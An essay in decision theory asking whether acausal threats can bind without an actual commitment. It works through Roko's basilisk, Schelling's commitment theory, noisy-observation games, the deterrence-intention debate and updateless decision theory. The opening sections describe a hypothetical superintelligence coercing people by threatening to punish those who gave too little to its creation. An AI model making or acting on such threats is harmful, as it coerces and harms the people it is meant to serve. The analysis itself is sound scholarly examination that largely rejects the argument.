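# Whether precommitment can make acausal threats and promises binding when no commitment is actually made

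## A threat from an agent that does not yet exist

Threats and promises are usually explained as working because the person who makes one can bind himself to carry it out, and the other party knows this before choosing. Some writers on decision theory, many of them on internet forums, have discussed a case in which the agent behind the threat comes into existence only after its targets have acted. The best-known example comes from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, where the user Roko wrote in July 2010 that a future superintelligence "may have precommitted to punish" people who knew about the risk of human extinction and did not give all their disposable income to reducing it.

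The superintelligence does not exist when those people decide how much to give. It has not committed itself to anything, and nobody has made a commitment on its behalf. Even if it binds itself on the first day of its existence, that will be too late to affect how much anyone gave. It is therefore unclear how a commitment that no one has made could put pressure on anybody.

### Roko's argument and its reception

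Roko took for granted several ideas common on the forum. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), meaning, roughly, human goals with room left for moral progress. In Roko's scenario, this benevolent machine makes the threat. His argument, with its unstated steps filled in, runs as follows.

1. People may one day build a superintelligence that has CEV as its goal.
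2. Such an agent would do a great deal of good, so by its own values it should exist as soon as possible.
3. Whether and when it comes to exist depends partly on how much people give now to reducing the risk of extinction.
4. People who expected punishment for giving too little would give more.
5. The agent cannot reach back and change what they gave. But if it takes account of how earlier people predicted its behaviour, it will see punishment as part of what drew the money out of them, and it will punish.
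6. People who have thought about the agent in these terms are in the best position to predict it, so it has most reason to punish them.

Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust but thought that a utilitarian agent would inflict it anyway. The RationalWiki entry *Roko's basilisk* preserves a longer extract from his post, in which he adds that someone who gives more out of fear of the agent makes it even more likely to want to punish them.

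The argument depends most on its fifth step, which the LessWrong wiki explains with two agents, Alice and Bob, who live at different times and know each other's source code. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice can read this in the code before Bob exists. If she is certain that he will exist one day, her knowledge of what he would do seems to force her to pay, although Bob has sent no message and signed nothing. The wiki puts "seemingly" in front of "blackmail", and this qualification is justified because Alice has an exact copy of Bob's program and is certain that he will exist, whereas Roko's donors have a few guesses about a machine that nobody has designed.

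Roko offered all this as a reason not to build the agent. One commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to raise a mob against the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which was working towards such a machine, than to bring it donations. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks," as quoted in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He wanted the machine to have a different goal, under which it could not use negative incentives against people who were trying to reduce the risk. Later accounts often present his argument as a case for supporting the project. The RationalWiki entry does so by comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that the stakes alone make it prudent to believe in God. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, the sites that describe it this way cite nobody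 who used it to raise money.

Other users of the forum largely rejected the argument. Their main objection was that a superintelligence, once it existed, would gain nothing by punishing people for decisions they had already made. It is harder to tell how many took some version of the idea seriously, because the two estimates given here are impressions and neither writer had a count. Gwern, a long-standing user, thought only a few did. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* answered that almost nobody accepted Roko's reasoning as he presented it, but that many had found something similar plausible.

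Yudkowsky deleted the post and its discussion within hours and banned the topic from the forum for several years. He later wrote that he had thought Roko's scenario was obviously wrong but feared that some unknown variant might work.

### Threats, promises and commitments

The word "precommitted" has a stricter meaning in game theory than in Roko's sentence. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007), a study of what players gain by binding themselves, treats a commitment as a limit that a player places on its own freedom of action. A player makes a *precommitment* by removing some of its own later options, or attaching a penalty to them, before the other party chooses.

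A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet, such as "punish the target if it refuses, and otherwise leave it alone". A *threat* is a policy of harming the target if it does not comply, and a *promise* is a policy of benefiting the other party if it helps. Carrying out the harm or the benefit leaves the agent that does so somewhat worse off. Harrenstein and colleagues point out that an unconditional threat is strategically empty, because a target who expects harm whatever it does has no reason to comply.

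They also note that a successful threat is never carried out, whereas someone who makes a promise intends to fulfil it once the other party has done its share. The question of *follow-through* (carrying out a threat or promise after the other party has already acted) therefore arises for threats only when they have failed, and for promises when they have worked.

The order of commitments also matters. Harrenstein and colleagues assume that players commit in a fixed sequence and that every commitment is absolutely binding. On those assumptions, a player who commits early can credibly threaten to do something that will hurt both sides. Without the early commitment, the threat is not credible, because once the other player has moved, the threatener does best to accept the result. This idea is central to Reinhard Selten's account of rational play in sequential games, which excludes threats that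 a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came. Roko's superintelligence cannot make its threat credible by committing early, because the donors move before it can bind itself.

If the threat has any force, it must be *acausal*, working through one agent's prediction of another, or through a similarity between them, with no causal influence running from the later choice to the earlier one. It is doubtful that "precommitment" is a good name for this, and the LessWrong wiki's editors seem to have wavered over it. An earlier version of the wiki page attributed follow-through on acausal threats to "the same precommitment methods" that allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A later edit kept the comparison but removed the word "precommitment".

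### Playing against a copy

The idea that an agent might get the benefits of a commitment without making one comes from the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against a perfect psychological twin. The two cannot communicate, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

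*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. An agent who follows it reasons that her choice does not affect what happens in the other room. Defecting brings her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates, and $1,000 instead of nothing if her twin defects. She gains an extra $1,000 either way, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and both leave with $1,000.

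The opposing argument is that the players in both rooms follow the same reasoning, so they must either both cooperate or both defect. An agent who asks how that reasoning should conclude is therefore choosing between $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation and $1,000 for mutual defection, and she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such agents do not need binding precommitments, since they can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

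*Policy-selecting* theories reach the same result in a slightly different way. The most prominent is updateless decision theory (UDT), which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed. In its standard form, as the LessWrong editors describe it, an agent picks the best policy, a mapping from observations to actions, rather than the best action. They add that nobody has fully formalised the theory. The difference hardly matters against a copy, because the player observes nothing before she moves and her policy is just "cooperate" or "defect". It matters when an agent learns something first, as a threatener does when it sees whether the target has complied before deciding whether to punish. An agent that evaluates acts one at a time does what is best now, given what it has seen. An agent that selects policies follows the rule that would have been best before it saw anything, even where the act itself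 brings only a loss.

Many philosophers reject this way of reasoning. The LessWrong editors call CDT the most popular theory among working decision theorists. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the standard defence of CDT to the philosopher James Joyce and to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle with the same structure in which a predictor replaces the twin. According to this defence, such puzzles reward irrational people. The cooperating twins end up richer, but each still turned down $1,000 she could have taken. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these puzzles don't punish an agent for how she reasons. The payoff depends only on what she does or what others predict she will do, and she can influence both.

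### One threat in numbers

A small example separates the parts of Roko's claim. A threatener wants something from a target. If the target gives it, the target loses 10 and the threatener gains 20. If the target refuses, the threatener can punish it, in which case the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 1. Both get 0 if there is no threat, or if the target refuses and is not punished.

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
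|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target complies | −10 | +20 |
| The target refuses and the threatener punishes | −100 | −1 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does not punish | 0 | 0 |

If the target thinks it would be punished for refusing with probability *p*, it expects to lose 100*p* by refusing and is certain to lose 10 by complying. A target that cares only about these losses complies when *p* is greater than one in ten. If the threatener does not exist yet, the target must also allow for the chance that it never will. If that chance is one half, the target complies only if it thinks the threatener, if it did exist, would punish a refusal with probability above one in five.

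Once the target has refused, the threatener can no longer get the 20. It can punish and end with −1, or do nothing and end with 0, and it gains nothing from the target's loss of 100. Punishing would still be worse than doing nothing even if it reduced the threatener's payoff by only 0.01. The forum's users raised this objection against Roko, and in a 2014 explanation Yudkowsky called it the most blatant obstacle to the whole idea. A commenter on the LessWrong page allowed for one exception, an agent that wants to establish its credibility. That agent also gains from punishing because other targets are watching. The exception does not apply to this example, which has one target, one occasion and no audience.

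A threatener that follows CDT will therefore not punish, and a target that knows this can refuse without being punished. A threatener that selects policies instead compares the rules "punish refusals" and "never punish" as though the target had not yet chosen. If the target foresees the rule and complies because of it, "punish refusals" is worth 20 and "never punish" is worth 0. If the target would refuse in any case, "punish refusals" is worth −1 and "never punish" is still worth 0. So selecting policies does not by itself favor punishing. The better rule depends on how the target responds to the rule it foresees, and the target is trying to foresee which rule the threatener will choose.

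A real precommitment would prevent this circle from starting. The threatener would bind itself where the target could see it, and the target would then choose between −10 and −100. Roko's superintelligence cannot do this, which leaves three questions. What could lead a target to put the chance of punishment above one in ten when nobody has made a commitment? If the target refuses anyway, would the threatener actually punish it, at a loss of 1 to itself? And how much does the threat's force depend on the target's own readiness to give in or merely, as Yudkowsky suggested in his 2010 reply to Roko, on its thinking about the threatener in enough detail?

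## How an actual commitment changes what others expect

A commitment made before the target chooses changes the threatener's incentives, and the target chooses knowing that they have changed. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates this with the sale of a house. The seller knows that the buyer would pay up to $20,000, so he has no reason to believe the buyer who says he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer then signs an enforceable contract with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows it to the seller. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller takes the $16,000 unless he would rather lose the sale out of spite.

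The buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse. As Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* but not the book itself.

The bet fixes the most the buyer will pay, whatever the seller does, while a threat fixes how the threatener will respond to the target's choice. Schelling uses the word "threat" only for a response the threatener would clearly prefer not to make when the time came. A landowner who says he will shoot a trespasser is making a threat, but one who says he will call the police is only giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If the threatener in the running example gained 1 by punishing, instead of losing 1, the target would expect punishment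 without any commitment.

### What makes a commitment effective

The threatener has to commit before the target chooses. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, compares this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", the idea that one party to an accident may still be able to prevent it after the other no longer can. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves the last clear chance to the other driver, who must give way if he realises what has happened. Schelling thinks the target's best defence is to do the forbidden thing before the threat is made, because the threatener then has neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate. Roko's donors always choose before any such commitment has been made.

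The commitment must also be hard to undo. Schelling treats it as a penalty that the threatener attaches to its own failure to act, and this penalty must be larger than what the threatener loses by punishing. Suppose the threatener deposits 2 with a third party, who will keep the money if the target refuses and the threatener does not punish it. After a refusal, the threatener loses 1 by punishing and 2 by holding back, so it punishes. If the deposit were only 0.5, the threatener would rather give it up, and a target that could work this out would refuse. However, the target can offer to pay the third party to cancel the arrangement. The threatener can avoid this by handing the decision to somebody who wants to punish, or by staking a reputation that it needs for later dealings.

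A threat also has to depend on what the target does. Harrenstein and colleagues show why with a two-player game in which Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. Row's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

If Column binds itself to left, Row plays top and Column gets 2. If Column binds itself to right, Row plays bottom and Column gets 1. Column does better by binding itself to play right if Row plays top and left if Row plays bottom. Row now gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it plays bottom, and Column gets 3.

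Harrenstein and colleagues call a set of commitments an *extortion* if each player's commitment is the best available to it, given the commitments others made earlier. They suggest that when commitments are conditional, each player's commitment in an extortion amounts to one promise and a number of threats. They give a procedure for finding the best commitment for the player who commits first in a two-player game. The player picks the outcome it likes best and promises to do its part in it. For everything else the opponent might do, it threatens the reply that hurts the opponent most. If the opponent would still gain by doing something else, the player repeats this with its next-best outcome.

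In the running example, the threatener's best outcome is compliance without punishment. It promises to leave a compliant target alone and threatens to punish a refusal. The target would rather comply and get −10 than be punished and get −100, so the search ends there. The procedure leaves out the loss of 1 that the threatener would suffer by punishing, because it assumes that every commitment will hold. On that assumption, Harrenstein and colleagues also prove that a player in a two-player game never loses by making a conditional commitment first. The proof does not extend to three players, and they give an example in which committing first leaves a player worse off than committing last.

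None of this helps the threatener if the target does not know about the commitment. Schelling says that a commitment the other side cannot see or understand gives up flexibility needlessly. He imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding and people bargain by letter. The words take effect when the writer signs, but the other party learns of them only when the letter arrives, and by then he may have signed a commitment of his own. But a target that wrongly believes the threatener is bound will behave just as it would if the threatener were bound, so Schelling says that the commitment behind a threat may be "real or fake".

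### When it pays to comply

Since a commitment works through what the target believes, two probabilities are enough to describe its effect. Let *p* be the chance, in the target's estimate, that the threatener will punish it if it refuses, and let *q* be the chance that the threatener will punish it if it complies. Let *h* be the harm and *d* the cost of complying. By refusing, the target expects to lose *ph*. By complying, it loses *d* for certain and expects to lose a further *qh*. It should comply only if

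(*p* − *q*) × *h* > *d*.

In the running example, *h* is 100 and *d* is 10, so the target should comply only if *p* − *q* is greater than 0.1. The earlier threshold of 0.1 for *p* alone applies only if a target that complies is safe.

Schelling reaches the same threshold by asking how likely a threatener must make its punishment for the threat to work. On his scale, the target gets 1 if it refuses and escapes punishment, 0 if it complies, and −*X* if it refuses and is punished. The threat works if the probability of punishment is greater than 1/(1 + *X*). When the payoffs in the running example are measured relative to complying, in units of 10, *X* is 9 and the threshold is again one in ten.

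A target that complies may still suffer the harm. Schelling mentions a robber's gun that goes off before the victim can hand anything over, and a watchdog that bites people who keep off the property. He supposes that the risk of such accidents rises in proportion to the risk of punishment for refusing. If the dog bites people who come in with probability *p* and people who stay out with half that probability, *q*, then *p* must be above 0.2 for *p* − *q* to be above 0.1.

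The threatener may also be unable to tell who complied. A voter in a secret ballot cannot prove how he voted, so his vote does not affect his chance of being punished. *p* therefore equals *q*, and the threat has no force however great the harm. For the same reason, a threat often needs an accompanying promise. Schelling observes that relentless pursuit alone will not make spies reveal themselves, and that one must also promise immunity to those who come forward.

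If the threatener follows CDT, a visible, binding commitment to punish only refusals raises *p* from zero to one and leaves *q* at zero. But committing is risky for the threatener, because the target may have unusual preferences or may never receive the message. In the running example, the threatener gains 20 if the threat works and loses 1 if it has to punish, so the commitment is worth making as long as the chance of failure is below 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

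### A commitment seen through noise

Schelling's buyer could show the seller the contract. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the second player's observation of the first player's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs in Bagwell's example. A leader and a follower each choose between S and C. S stands for Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which one firm sets its output before the other, and C stands for Cournot, who analysed markets in which firms choose simultaneously. The leader's payoff comes first.

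| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, so the follower also plays C and both get 4. If the leader goes first and the follower sees the move, the follower does best to copy it, since copying S gives it 2 rather than 1 and copying C gives it 4 rather than 3. The leader therefore plays S and gets 5, which is 1 more than it gets without the ability to commit.

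Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, which is right 99 times in 100. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. If the leader always played S in equilibrium, the follower would be certain of this, so it would treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But the leader would then switch to C, because against a follower who always plays S it gets 6 from C and only 5 from S. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises has both choosing C and the follower ignoring the signal. The same argument holds if the signal is wrong only once in a million times, because a follower certain that the leader will play S would still treat a signal of C as an error.

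Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, the game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. If the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the leader plays S with probability 0.99. A signal of C is then as likely to come from a leader who played C as from a mistaken report of S, so the follower is indifferent between his two replies. He plays S whenever the signal is S, and about 49 per cent of the time when it is C. The leader expects about 4.99, almost the full 5. The signal is useful again because the follower is no longer certain what the leader has done. In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1 per cent of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of how players settle on one equilibrium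 among several to argue for the one that favours the leader.

Bagwell's leader always gets 1 less from committing to S than from playing C against the same reply, whereas a threatener bears the loss from punishing only when its threat fails. In the running example, a target that is certain the threatener has bound itself will comply whatever signal it sees, so the threatener gets 20 whether or not it has bound itself. It gains nothing by dropping the commitment, so this equilibrium survives the noise. But if the binding device costs anything, the threatener would do better not to buy it, and Bagwell's argument applies again. There is a mixed equilibrium here too. If the device costs 1 and the signal is right 99 per cent of the time, the threatener binds itself about 92 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 18.99, compared with 19 if the target could observe the commitment perfectly.

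Later work suggests that the effect of noise depends a good deal on its form. Bagwell's theorem requires that every signal be possible after every action. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) examines two firms choosing quantities when the follower's reading of the leader's quantity can be off by only a limited amount, so some readings rule out some quantities. The leader keeps an advantage if the possible error is small enough. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, allow for any number of leaders and followers. They find that, outside special cases, at least one of the outcomes that rational play would produce without noise remains approximately intact when the noise is small.

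Observing the leader's move may also be costly for the follower. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small observation cost leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the follower could not see the move at all, although commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium in which commitment keeps all its value.

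### How people played the game

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using money payoffs with the same structure as his. The main sessions had 120 economics undergraduates, 40 in each of three treatments. The signal was always right in one treatment, wrong 1 per cent of the time in another, and wrong 10 per cent in the third. Half the students were leaders and half were followers, and they played five rounds, each against a new opponent.

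In the treatments with noise, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower had to decide before opening the envelope. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with 10 per cent noise.

| Treatment | Leaders playing S, first round | Leaders playing S, last round | All rounds |
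|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% noise | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10% noise, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10% noise, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

Bagwell's equilibrium requires followers to ignore the signal and always play C, but they played C in only 16 of the 212 cases where the signal was S. Most followers acted as if the signal were accurate, and the leaders learned to rely on this. Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players keep the advantage of moving first. The leaders' last-round choices fit the mixed equilibrium, but followers saw a signal of C so rarely that their side of it is hard to test.

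Bagwell's prediction was most accurate in the first round with 10 per cent noise, when only 10 of 31 leaders across the two sessions played S. A one-off threat to a target with no experience of the threatener looks more like that round than like the later ones, so the experiment is weaker evidence for such threats than its final rounds suggest.

### When there is nothing to observe

Even the noisiest of these signals gave the follower some information about what the leader had done, whereas a signal that is right half the time gives none. Turocy calculated that Bagwell's game has an equilibrium with a high chance of commitment only if the signal is right at least three times in four or at most one time in four, since a signal that is usually wrong is just as informative as one that is equally often right. Between those limits, the leader plays C and the follower ignores the signal.

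Roko's post gave its readers a signal of this last kind. Schelling insists that a threatener must communicate both the threat and the commitment behind it. The post described a threat, but it could not show that anyone was bound to carry it out. Roko had no access to the machine and would have written the same post whether or not it was going to punish anybody. Readers who found his reasoning persuasive might raise their estimate of *p*, but they would be responding to his argument and not to anything the threatener had done.

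Donors are like a house seller who has heard that buyers sometimes make bets but has never seen a contract. He can still guess how a particular buyer will behave from what sort of person the buyer is. A donor can likewise predict the machine's behavior by asking what an agent with its goals would do or, if its program were available, by reading it. The donor must also estimate *q*, which depends on whether the machine could find out, perhaps many years later, who had given enough. If the donor's estimate of *p* − *q* is above 0.1, that is because of the donor's beliefs about the machine.

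## Acting as if one had committed

Once donors have acted, punishing them does nothing to advance the goals of Roko's machine, although the machine might have gained a good deal if they had expected punishment. This makes it difficult for a donor to predict the machine's behavior from its goals. Some philosophers and decision theorists think that the value of having had a policy can give an agent a reason to follow it later. The boldest version of this claim concerns *as-if commitment*, which means acting later as one would have bound oneself to act, even though one never did so.

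Philosophers first argued about an easier case, in which the agent actually forms an intention to punish, early enough to affect the target. Roko's machine had no intentions when they could still have affected its target. If an actual intention gives an agent no reason to punish, an intention it merely would have formed is unlikely to give it one.

### A right intention and a wrong act

The debate grew out of nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) argued that it can be right to intend a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, a later book that contains a version of the article, he imagines a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening retaliation. The nation is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to carry it out, but fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff.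 It also knows that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate after an attack, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and the fallout might destroy the human race.

In what Kavka calls a Special Deterrent Situation, a defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, and the intention would very likely prevent it. The stakes are so large that a utilitarian would strongly favour having the intention. Yet if the offence took place anyway, the defender ought not to carry out the intention. Kavka concedes that such situations are rare in practice, because a defender can usually bluff.

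His conclusion contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to form the intention to do what one knows to be wrong. He thinks the principle looks obvious because most intentions have no important effects apart from the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention, however, itself changes what the adversary does, and if it succeeds, the defender never has to act on it. Someone can therefore want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate at all.

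Wanting to have an intention is not enough to produce one. A vengeful person can intend to retaliate, but when a rational and morally good defender pledges to do so, Kavka regards him as only trying to form the intention. The defender still believes that he will have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If he does not treat those reasons as conclusive, he is not moral, and if he does but is disposed to retaliate anyway, he is not rational.

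The threatener in the running example has the same problem even though it has no moral scruples. It knows that punishing will lower its payoff by 1, so it cannot simply decide today to punish tomorrow. Unlike a deposit with a third party, an intention alone does not change its payoffs.

### From the intention to the act

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out when deterrence fails. MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

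1. Forming the intention to retaliate serves the agent's aims better than not forming it, so it is rational to form it.
2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something that it would be irrational to do.
3. The intention deters only if it would probably lead to retaliation, and a rational, free and well-informed agent would retaliate only if retaliation were rational.
4. Retaliation must therefore be rational, even though it does the agent no good when the time comes.

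These steps rest on Gauthier's general view of rationality. His agent works out which disposition it would be best to have, adopts it and then acts on it. The act is rational because the disposition is, whereas most accounts of self-interested choice hold that the rational act is the one that will serve the agent best.

MacIntosh points out that the reasoning seems to run from "it would help the agent if retaliation were rational" to "retaliation is rational", which does not follow. Even if the intention must be able to cause retaliation, that does not show that retaliation is rational. Someone who accepts step 2 but is sure that pointless retaliation is irrational will instead conclude that nobody can rationally form the intention, which is close to Kavka's own view.

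MacIntosh also reports an objection by Mark Vorobej that accepts Gauthier's focus on dispositions. The best disposition before an attack is one that leads to retaliation, but after an attack it is one that does not. In the running example, a disposition to punish may be worth 20 while the target is still deciding, but once the target has refused, the threatener loses 1 by having it and would lose nothing with a disposition to hold back. An agent that always wanted the best disposition would therefore change dispositions after the refusal. Gauthier answered that the agent had already allowed for the chance of failure when it adopted the disposition, so reconsidering would count the same fact twice. MacIntosh replies that the facts have changed, because the earlier choice weighed a chance of deterrence against a chance of having to retaliate, and deterrence is no longer possible.

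Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agreed with Kavka. Gauthier had charged that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis answered that one can consistently judge the two differently: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." Forming the intention is right because it offers the best chance of preventing the harm, and retaliating is wrong because it would only add more harm. Lewis admitted that if deterrence fails, the act one should perform may cause the act one should not, which he regarded as sad but not contradictory.

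He also limited the scope of the paradox. It does not arise for a defender who can get by with bluffing, who has made retaliation automatic, or who has staked a reputation in advance so that retaliating will serve some purpose. Schelling's threateners use these devices, which work by making the later choice unnecessary or by changing its consequences.

In a footnote, Lewis offers Gauthier a better argument than the ones he attributes to him. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so an agent who implants an intention in itself must also implant a desire that motivates it to act, and acting then satisfies that desire. Lewis replies that this makes the act rational only in a minimal sense, since it satisfies one desire at the expense of the agent's desires as a whole. MacIntosh goes further than Lewis. He thinks an agent in Kavka's situation can have good reason to change its preferences,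 after which it is rational both to intend retaliation and to retaliate.

A threatener that had taught itself to value punishment at 2 would gain 1 by punishing after a refusal, and Schelling would call this a warning, not a threat. But an agent has this reason to change its preferences only while the change can still affect the target. Roko's machine would come to value punishing donors after the last donation, when the change could no longer bring in any money.

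### Your Fatal Threat

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) tests Gauthier's view with cases in which people's useful dispositions come to harm them. He borrows Gauthier's assumption that we are too "translucent" to hide our dispositions from each other. A *threat-fulfiller* is disposed to carry out threats, and a *threat-ignorer* is disposed to ignore them. Either disposition may be worth having among translucent people.

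In Parfit's case Your Fatal Threat, you and I are on a desert island, and each of us can see exactly how the other is disposed to act. You become a threat-fulfiller and aim to enslave me by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. My only way to stay free is to become a threat-ignorer, since you will then see that threatening me is useless, and I succeed in becoming one. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut, and if I ignore you, we will both die.

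Gauthier's view seems to require me to keep the coconut. Parfit follows it through three principles about when it is rational to act on a disposition, which he labels (A), (B) and (C):

- (A): when we acquired it because we reasonably believed that doing so would make our lives go better.
- (B): when we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.
- (C): when we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now.

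I had good reason to become a threat-ignorer, so (A) implies that I should refuse and die. Gauthier once accepted this, but later moved to (B), under which I may give up the coconut because I now know that becoming a threat-ignorer was a disaster for me.

Parfit then changes the story so that I would have died some time ago had I not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition has made my life go better on balance, so (B) again implies that I should let you kill me. He also supposes that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so I will soon be free if I hand over the coconut. It would now be rational for me to lose the disposition if I could, and Parfit sees no reason why it should still be rational to act on it. Gauthier could avoid this objection by adopting (C), but that would undermine his main aim, which was to show that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so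 makes us worse off. Being trustworthy may help a person only while she is negotiating the agreement. If she can later break her promise quickly and in secret, (C) implies that she should.

The principles also differ on whether the threatener in the running example should punish. Suppose it acquires a lasting disposition to punish because it expects the target to give in, and the target refuses. Under (A), punishing is rational. Under (B), it is not, because the disposition has gained the threatener nothing and punishing would cost it 1. If an earlier target had paid 20, acquiring the disposition would still have been profitable overall, so punishing the later target would be rational under (B). Under (C), punishing is rational only if the disposition still benefits the threatener, for example because further targets are watching.

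Parfit also takes Lewis's side on whether a good policy can require a bad act. On this view, a deterrent policy works through the agent's disposition, and the acts that follow are its "unwelcome side-effects". Someone can endorse having the disposition, even though it will lead to these acts, without thinking the acts rational. Gauthier had also argued that people who believed his theory would do better than people who believed the ordinary one. Parfit replies that a useful belief can be false. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties act rationally, the belief would be useful but still false.

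Gauthier, Lewis and Parfit agree that an agent may do well to give itself a disposition to punish. They disagree about whether to call the resulting punishment rational, but Parfit's threat-fulfiller is equally dangerous on his account and on Gauthier's. It matters more to a target whether the threatener has the disposition and cannot get rid of it.

Roko's machine is different because it acquired no disposition while the donors were deciding. If it made itself a threat-fulfiller on its first day, it could not reasonably believe that this would change what people had already given or withheld. So even if Gauthier was right about the acts of an agent that has formed a useful disposition, none of the three principles gives the machine a reason to punish those donors. Such a reason must come from a theory that does not require the agent to have acquired a disposition beforehand.

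### Policies without a binding act

Updateless decision theory is meant to be such a theory. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post in which Wei Dai first set it out, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code and a string of data containing all the AI's memories and perceptions, and it must choose an output. This setup has no step that corresponds to Schelling's buyer signing his contract. The agent works out what its algorithm should do with a given string, and does it when that string arrives.

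Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain the reasoning with a case of blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can perfectly predict its actions has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The virus stays inactive for a day after its release, and the AI can stop it by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

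An AI that follows CDT pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An AI that selects policies compares "always pay" with "never pay". It chooses "never pay" because the researcher would leave such an agent alone, and it would follow that policy even if it saw the virus. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as acting as the agent would have precommitted to act. They observe that a CDT agent would also pay to bind itself to refuse before anyone stole its code, but would give in if it had missed the chance.

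Their general argument for selecting policies is that an agent loses nothing by doing so. A policy can include any response to any observation, including the responses an agent would choose by deciding step by step. The best policy must therefore be at least as good as deciding step by step when both are judged in advance. Soares and Fallenstein present the idea as following Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), although by then, as MacIntosh (2013) reports, Gauthier thought that people should not carry out an intention if they expect that doing so would leave them worse off than if they had never had it.

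The words "in advance" matter most. If the researcher mistakenly releases the virus against an agent that refuses, the agent loses $150 million instead of the $100 million it could have paid. Suppose he predicts wrongly with probability *e*, whichever policy the agent has, and releases the virus whenever he predicts payment. Refusing then costs 150*e* million on average, and paying costs 100(1 − *e*) million. Refusing is the better policy whenever *e* is below 0.4, but an agent that already faces the virus knows that the mistake has happened.

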